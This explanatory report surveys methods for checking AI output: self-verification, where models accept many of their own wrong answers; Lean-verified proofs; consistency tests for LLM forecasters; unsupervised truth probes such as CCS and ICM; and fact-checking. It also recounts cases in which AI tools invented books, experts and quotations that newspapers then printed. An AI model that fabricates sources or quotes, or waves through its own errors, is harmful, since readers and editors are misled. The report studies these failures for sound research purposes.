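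Reinforcement learning and related training raised the accuracy of Qwen3's solutions by 35.4% on average. It also made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, although they became better at checking answers from other model families.

Verifier gain makes this contrast look somewhat larger than it is. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, while a weaker model could gain more. A strong model's remaining errors may also be hard for any checker to spot.

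Developers can also train a separate verifier on solutions labelled right or wrong. Huang and colleagues count this as external feedback because the labels contain information that the solver's own assessment does not. However, Lu and colleagues cite studies in which verifiers accepted false solutions or rejected valid reasoning.

### Leniency towards their own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's leniency as a checker from the difficulty of the errors. The study tested six small open models that take both images and text, using five sets of questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

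Each model then judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model wrote each one. The statistical analysis adjusted for differences in how often the models accept answers in general and how hard their errors are to spot. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a model accepted half of another model's errors, these ratios would correspond to accepting 70% to 90% of its own.

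This could happen without the models recognising and favouring their own work, since a model that misreads an image when answering may misread it again when checking.

Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem, because when the models answered the question again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. If they repeated right answers 90% of the time, an assumed figure, a matching second answer would raise the probability that an answer is right from 41% (the models' average accuracy in one of the experiments) to only 44%.

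Other studies measure whether models prefer their own style of writing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge text, compares each judge's preferences with those of people and six unrelated judges. Most judges favoured text from themselves or their model family more than the people and unrelated judges did. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no such bias when models revise text to meet instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text, which a program cannot check in this way.

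### When a check adds information

A self-check is most useful when checking is easier than solving. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. If a model is asked when a bridge opened and answers 1934, checking that answer requires the same fact as producing it.

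The yogurt problem also has an easy check. At $5 for four, $37.50 buys 30 yogurts, which last Terry only 15 days. A calculator alone would not have found the mistake, because GPT-3.5 did the wrong multiplication, $2.50 times 15, but got the arithmetic right.

Jin and colleagues designed a check for medical images that replaces the original question with a narrower one. Suppose a model's first answer places a shadow in the left lung, and a second, generated without access to the first, places it in the right. The method turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on. A new run of the same model, given the image but neither answer, records an observation. The model then decides which answer the observation supports.

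With this method, the models accepted about 40% of wrong answers instead of more than 70%. Balanced accuracy rose from 56% to 61%, which is still not far above guessing.

The researchers also let the models revise their answers over five rounds. With ordinary self-checks, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the narrower questions, it ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but brought almost no overall improvement. All six models are small, and larger ones may do better.

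A tool can add information when the model's own judgement would only repeat its belief. Running a program shows what it does, and searching outside sources can turn up a fact that the model never learned. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback where it is available. Their example is code with clearly specified tests, where running the tests can reliably show whether the answer is correct.

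### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can go further and have a computer check every step of an argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked by computer down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had confirmed four things:

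- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools showed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof.

In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people also use separately written checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A model that checks its own answers lacks this independence. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, though these formal proofs assume set theory.

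Comparing a paper's theorem with the one in its code is necessary because valid code may prove something else. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could wrongly conclude that it proved the paper's main theorem.

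A mathematical proof is correct if each step follows from accepted axioms by the rules of logic, so once the theorem is stated correctly, the checker needs no evidence about the world. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A claim about an event has no such test. Suppose someone corrected the bridge notice's headline to three months, translated the notice into Lean and entered its sentences as axioms. The notice says that an inspection found cracks, so Lean would accept a short, valid proof that an inspection took place, even though nobody had inspected the bridge.

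## Consistency across related questions

Before an election's result is known, a checker can still compare a forecast of it with the same forecaster's answers to related questions. If a language model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, whichever party wins.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic test based on this idea. The program takes a forecasting question, has GPT-4o write logically related ones, and puts each question to the forecasting model separately. It then calculates how much a trader could earn without risk by betting against the answers.

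### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose each probability is the price of a bet that pays $1 if that party wins. A trader sells one bet on each party at 60 cents and takes in $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents.

A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they all fit into a single probability distribution. Statisticians call such probabilities coherent, but in this report's terms they are only consistent.

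At fixed prices, a trader could repeat the same bets forever and earn an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore simulate a market in which every trade moves the price. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If one of the two parties is certain to win, forecasts of 60% and 60% give a profit of 0.04. The paper counts forecasts as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what 50% and 60% give. Errors near 0% or 100% count for more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are ten points away from a total of 100%, as are 50% and 60%, but they give a profit of 0.057.

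Forecasts of 90% and 10% for the two parties in an election give a profit of exactly zero, and so do forecasts of 10% and 90%. The check doesn't use the election result, so a forecaster who is confident in the losing party passes as easily as one who is confident in the winner.

Accuracy needs a separate measure, usually the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the average score over the two questions, one about each party.

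| Forecast for party A / party B | Guaranteed profit | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 10% / 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Changing the forecasts from 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% improves the score by only 0.01, whoever wins. If B wins, the inconsistent forecasts in the first row are far more accurate than the consistent ones in the third.

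Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered similar questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who gives a 5% probability to events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything else about them.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions whose outcomes were already known. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score for six of the study's ten types of check. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

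| Check | What should hold | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same event in other words has the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is no more probable than either alone | 0.68 | 0.54 |
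| Or | "A or B" is at least as probable as either alone | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best predictor of accuracy, perhaps because it requires a forecaster to judge how one event affects another. The negation check was an unreliable predictor, and on the news questions, models that did better on it tended to forecast slightly worse.

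The correlation arises partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. The first measure of inconsistency, combined across the ten checks, predicted accuracy only a little better than this exam, which is unrelated to forecasting. A second measure, which allows for random variation between answers, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

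Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found an even closer link in newer models. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. One set of answers gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 81.67% to either, but the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who buys those two bets and sells the third makes about 3.3 cents whatever the stock does, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

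The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar, compared with 20 cents for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy ranking is less certain because the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and just 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes.

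Andrews and Sarkar stress that forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

In the paper's other experiments, when GPT-OSS-120B answered the same question five times, 95% of its answers were identical, so asking again would have revealed little. Comparing its answers across related questions still exposed conflicts. Irrelevant notes in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made these conflicts worse. The worst notes raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

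When the model received all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model could then make the numbers add up without any more information about the stock.

### Making forecasts consistent

If the true probabilities are always consistent, a forecaster that gets closer to them should also become more consistent, but it can become more consistent without getting closer to them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove the trader's profit. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They also note that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

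Training a model to forecast seems to make its forecasts more consistent, though not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tests a small model trained by reinforcement learning on the checks by Paleka and colleagues, which measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from contradictory forecasts. After training, that profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but the model did worse on the negation check.

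Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show why repairing inconsistent forecasts is difficult. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by at least five also wins by at least one, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The smallest repair is to make both forecasts 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the repair makes it less accurate.

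The researchers compared several repairs on forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web for news published before each question.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency between exclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model reconciles them without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
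| A model trained on past outcomes reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every inconsistency did least for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. The best method learned from past outcomes and used the evidence behind each forecast. Without that evidence, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. In the election example, the numbers 40% and 50% alone give no reason to trust one forecast more than the other, but the evidence does, because one forecast rests on recent polls and the other on general economic conditions.

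### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers have also tried to use consistency to find the truth. They want a method for questions that people can't answer reliably, where a model trained on human labels would learn human mistakes.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's internal state without using any correct answers.

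1. For each yes-or-no question, a program writes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The language model reads each statement, and the program records its internal state.
3. The program subtracts the average state for all the "yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "no" statements. This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
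4. The probe turns each adjusted state into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be true.

Call the two scores p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term repeats the negation check. If a question has a clear answer, exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. But a probe could satisfy this term by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The second term prevents that by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to 0.

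| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the probe's answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The loss therefore can't be used to tell a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by reporting whichever direction was more accurate on the test questions, which requires the correct answers. They also suggest a way to find the direction without the correct answers, using statements joined by "and".

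CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9% when it answered directly, but CCS stayed above 82%. CCS seemed to be reading something that the model represented correctly even when its answers were wrong.

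### Banana, shed and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. The probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property and the opposite if it doesn't. The scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

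The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so the researchers tested this with film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

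In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice sorted texts correctly by topic except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give for new texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

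Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the second result has another explanation. The probe may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Under either explanation, the probe was not detecting whether the review itself was positive or negative.

The consistency term may also contribute little to the method's success. A standard technique with no consistency requirement, which finds the direction in which the paired internal states differ most, made similar predictions to CCS. The method's success seems to come mostly from pairing the statements and subtracting the averages.

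### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter requirement. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of statements true or false so that each label is easy to predict from the others. It uses pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to follow instructions.

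To measure this mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every statement and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Giving every statement the same label would also be easy to predict, so the algorithm subtracts the number of logical contradictions, I:

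score = α × mutual predictability − I

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
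4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Four of these follow the rule that each pair needs one "true" and one "false". Two of the four mix the concepts, for example by calling both honesty and hacking harmless, so the labels in one pair are a poor guide to those in the other. The other two are the sensible labelling, with statements 2 and 4 true, and its exact reverse. Both are equally consistent logically, and the sensible one scores higher only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

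With thousands of statements, nobody can try every labelling, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It starts with a few statements, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another statement and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the permitted combinations for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
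4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and it becomes stricter as the search continues.

The algorithm can revisit statements it has labelled and correct early mistakes. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels, with CCS for comparison.

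| Task | Correct labels | Labels from one person each | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |

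On the last task, people were right only 60% of the time, so the model appears to have used knowledge it could not have learned from human labels.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The algorithm labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and a model trained on those labels scored the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. Another Anthropic model judged the comparison, so the results measure agreement with that model's preferences.

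The researchers showed the limits of ICM with a deliberately impossible task, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects "better poem" with the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's summary for Anthropic's blog, says that people still have to describe the task, since the algorithm gives them limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

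### Simpler methods come close

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produce the gain. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples in its prompt and with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of that gap, depending on the dataset. The examples apparently help the model recognise the task and the form of the answer even when their labels are random.

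In one simple method, the model labels some statements, a program removes the contradictions, and the model uses the results as examples for labelling more statements. This method closed between 83% and 100% of the gap. It never calculates mutual predictability, but it may increase it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones.

These results make ICM's scores less impressive, since much simpler methods also come close to correct labels on the same tests. Shrivastava and colleagues had further reasons for caution:

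- The logical rule for TruthfulQA reveals part of the answer. Four replies name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the largest European city that isn't a capital (the first three are capitals). The rule requires the same label for all four because all four are marked false in the dataset. If the model recognises one as false, it gets the others right automatically.
- They could not reproduce some of the results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%.
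- With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the simpler methods gained less or collapsed.

### Tests where truth has competition

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are too easy for another reason: in most of them, truth is the most noticeable difference between the statements. Real questions may also have a political slant, match a popular belief, or have no factual answer.

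The researchers tested CCS, a method much like the simple one above, and several others on Llama 3.1 models. They did not run ICM itself, which is much slower. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from correctly labeled examples of an easy task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger.

The first test used maths problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added to each problem a distracting feature unrelated to which solution was right. When the prompt included a claim that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss was largest for the feature that a model would be most likely to treat as a clue to the answer.

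The second test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods sorted the statements mainly by politics, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all still sorted by politics. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

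A third test mixed the maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Opinions have no correct label, so a good method should give them scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of statement the same way, and close to 100% if it gave all the opinions a middling score. Every method stayed below 60%, even though some separated right from wrong maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A user who saw only the scores could have mistaken an opinion for an established fact.

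Training sets with almost no bad examples also caused problems. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no method trained on it exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at detecting malicious ones. A probe trained only on the easy number task reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable across the tests. One combines many probes, in the hope that at least some track the truth. The other trains a probe on both the CCS loss and correctly labelled easy examples. An earlier proposal, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar statements before subtracting the averages, to reduce the influence of a distracting feature. It made no appreciable difference on the maths problems with the professor.

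All these experiments used models far weaker than today's. A stronger model might represent truth more prominently, but Farquhar and colleagues expect it also to represent people's beliefs better, because those beliefs help it predict what people write. These methods are meant for situations where people have no correct answers to compare with the labels, so a failure could also go unnoticed.

### Many labellings are consistent

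These failures occur because consistency alone doesn't determine which answers are correct. If a method has to answer 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, the rule that a statement and its negation need opposite labels permits 2²⁰ sets of answers, or about a million, and only one is entirely correct. This is a numerical example of the alternative-systems objection to coherentism.

Mutual predictability excludes most wrong sets of labels that contain no contradictions, because they follow no pattern. But labels that follow a professor's opinion, political leaning or a widespread misconception can also be free of contradictions, and they are easy to predict from one another. The method returns the pattern that is most prominent in the model. That pattern was truth in the original tests, but often something else in the later ones.

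More consistency checks would not necessarily help, because a person who is wrong can be consistent. If Alice wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1934, she also believes that it was open in 1935 and did not open in 1932. A model that predicts her answers correctly will produce labels that satisfy every logical rule connecting those statements.

Correct labels from an outside source can distinguish truth from an alternative such as "what the professor thinks", but only if they cover questions on which the two differ. If the professor is right in every labelled example, the labels fit both equally well. One labelled example in which the professor is wrong is enough to rule out the alternative.

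## Invented experts and books in published articles

In May 2025 two American newspapers, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer, printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which do not exist. The headline, the descriptions and the authors' names fit together, so a consistency check would have found little wrong. Readers on social media noticed the invented titles and attributed them to AI.

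### A reading list with ten invented books

The list appeared in "Heat Index", a summer supplement that both papers had licensed from King Features, which sells ready-made features to newspapers. The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had relied on AI to put the list together.

The reading list's first recommendation was *Tidewater Dreams*, a "climate fiction novel" by Isabel Allende, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025). Another was *The Rainmakers* by Percival Everett, set in a future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. Allende and Everett are real novelists, but neither wrote the book attributed to them. The Daily Wire (2025) reports that NPR counted only five real titles. One was Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*.

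The list would probably have passed all of these tests:

| Test | What the checker would compare | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline and body | "Summer reading list for 2025" with 15 recommendations | They match |
| Contradiction | Entries about 15 different books | No conflict |
| Coherence | Each plot with its author and the theme of summer reading | They fit |
| Purpose | The aim of helping readers choose a book with the titles, authors and plots supplied | Nothing seems to be missing |

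Asking the AI model for the same recommendations many times might have exposed some of the inventions, if it had made up a different Allende novel each time. But the newspapers had only the finished pages, so they had no repeated answers to compare.

The evidence against the list came from outside it. The list credited the novelist Min Jin Lee with a book called *Nightshade Market*. PEN America reports that she said she had not written it and would not be writing it. Buscaglia admitted the mistake to 404 Media, saying, "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious."

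Nobody at the Sun-Times had reviewed the supplement. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the paper's owner, told 404 Media that the company had wrongly assumed King Features had an editorial process for it. King Features said the writer had not disclosed his use of AI. The Sun-Times also acknowledged that it had presented the section without saying it came from another company, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases by the trade publication Press Gazette. The paper now requires licensed material to meet its own editorial standards and carry a label.

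The Inquirer had printed the list three days before the Sun-Times. Both papers printed the same supplement, so a reader who found *Tidewater Dreams* in both would still have had only one source for the book.

### An art therapist quoted more than 30 times

The supplement also quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos, professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado". The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop* (2025) includes Campos among the supplement's made-up experts. Other invented experts have appeared in many more publications.

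In September 2026 Press Gazette reported on "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the resident expert of a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. News outlets had quoted her more than 30 times in the preceding months. Forbes quoted her on low-effort self-care, Parade on retirement, Glamour on "crying therapy", and Vice on which wall colour calms a dog. Press Gazette found no sign of her practice online. Qwoted, a service through which journalists find people to quote, removed her profile after her details turned out to be false.

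A quotation about crying suits an article about crying therapy, and an art therapist is a plausible source for it. The article's headline, body and aim of offering expert advice can therefore be consistent with each other. The range of topics is a little odd for one art therapist, but an editor at Vice who saw only the article about dogs would not have noticed.

The advice may even be correct. Suppose one of the quotations had an art therapist named Eleni Nicolaou saying that crying can relieve stress. Medical studies could support the claim about crying without showing that she exists. A checker that drops the speaker when it splits the text into claims would check only the advice.

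Searching for her name could have misled an editor further. By the thirtieth article, a search would have found articles in Forbes, Glamour and other well-known publications that called her a therapist. If they had all relied on the same profile, their agreement would be no better evidence than the profile alone. An editor would need a source that did not depend on that profile, such as a professional register or a university that had taught her.

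In January 2026, *Named* (Waugh, 2026) listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press. By July, Qwoted had banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts, according to *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). That total also includes people who used AI to write their comments or spoke about subjects outside their expertise, so it is not a count of invented people.

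### Invented words from a real politician

A quotation can be false even when the speaker is real and the opinion sounds like theirs. In April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as demanding that "turncoats" who had switched parties resign and stand for election again. According to the newspaper's correction, quoted by Tobitt, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The Times published the correction more than two weeks after the article.

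Poilievre had criticised politicians who switch parties, so the invented words fit what a well-informed reader would expect. But he had not used the word "turncoats". In the speech that the corrected article quotes, he said that constituents should be able to petition to remove such members, which is a different proposal. To find the error, a checker has to compare the quoted words with a recording or transcript of the speech.

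The Dutch freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations that he could not verify in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and media executive. Vandermeersch explained that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and then worked from the summaries. Comparing his posts with the summaries would not have exposed the invented quotations, because the summaries already contained them.

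### Searching for evidence claim by claim

All three kinds of fabrication call for the same procedure:

1. The checker splits the text into claims and keeps the speaker and the date with each one.
2. It searches for evidence on each claim, leaving out sources that copied the text or relied on the same informant.
3. It judges whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim.
4. It reports the claims for which it found nothing separately from those it found to be false.

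Applied to the cases above, the procedure would give results like these.

| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel Allende is a novelist | An encyclopedia | Supported |
| Allende wrote *Tidewater Dreams* | Library catalogues and her publisher's list | Nothing found |
| Min Jin Lee wrote *Nightshade Market* | Library catalogues, then Lee herself | Contradicted |
| Eleni Nicolaou practises art therapy in Cyprus | Professional registers and records of the practice | Nothing found |
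| Poilievre spoke of "turncoats" in a March speech | A recording or transcript | Contradicted |

Programs can do much of this work. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early example called SAFE. A language model splits an answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. For each relevant claim, the model writes a Google query, then uses the results to write the next one. Finally, it labels the claim supported or not supported.

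Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those 100 were typical and every shared verdict was right, SAFE was right about 93% of the time. That is an upper limit, because SAFE and the raters could agree on a wrong verdict. Even at 93%, SAFE would misjudge about two claims in a text containing 30 claims.

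The comparison also favoured SAFE, because it could search the whole web while the human raters had worked from Wikipedia. SAFE cost 19 cents per answer, compared with four dollars for a human rater.

Checkers of this kind can be slow because they make separate requests for each claim. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a text together with its search results and to extract and judge all the claims at once. The model was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, the older checker it imitates. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual texts and at 0.94 for language models' average scores. The lower figure matters more to an editor checking one article. Both figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than accuracy, so the new model may have learned VeriScore's mistakes.

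These programs usually summarise their results as a score based on the share of supported claims. True statements about Allende would raise the score of the entry for *Tidewater Dreams*, so the list of unsupported claims is more useful to an editor.

### The European Broadcasting Union's audit

AI assistants make many errors even when they search the web for outside sources. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated an audit led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

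The full study, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), bases its main figures on 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. Raters judged whether the cited source supports the answer (sourcing, a matter of faithfulness) separately from whether the facts and quotations are right (accuracy).

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | Answers with a significant problem of any kind |
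|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, with a range of 18% to 22% across the four assistants. The 45% figure is therefore not the share of answers with false facts. It also depends heavily on Gemini, which often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Without Gemini, the rate of sourcing problems falls from 31% to about 18%, close to the rate of accuracy problems.

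An answer from Gemini attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but none of its five links led to CBC. The explanation could still be correct. An answer can also follow its source and be wrong, as with Copilot's answer that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", which was based on a BBC article from 2006.

Outdated information also led chatbots to give false but consistent answers. In late May 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot also named Francis but included the date of his death, so a consistency check could have caught its error but not the other two.

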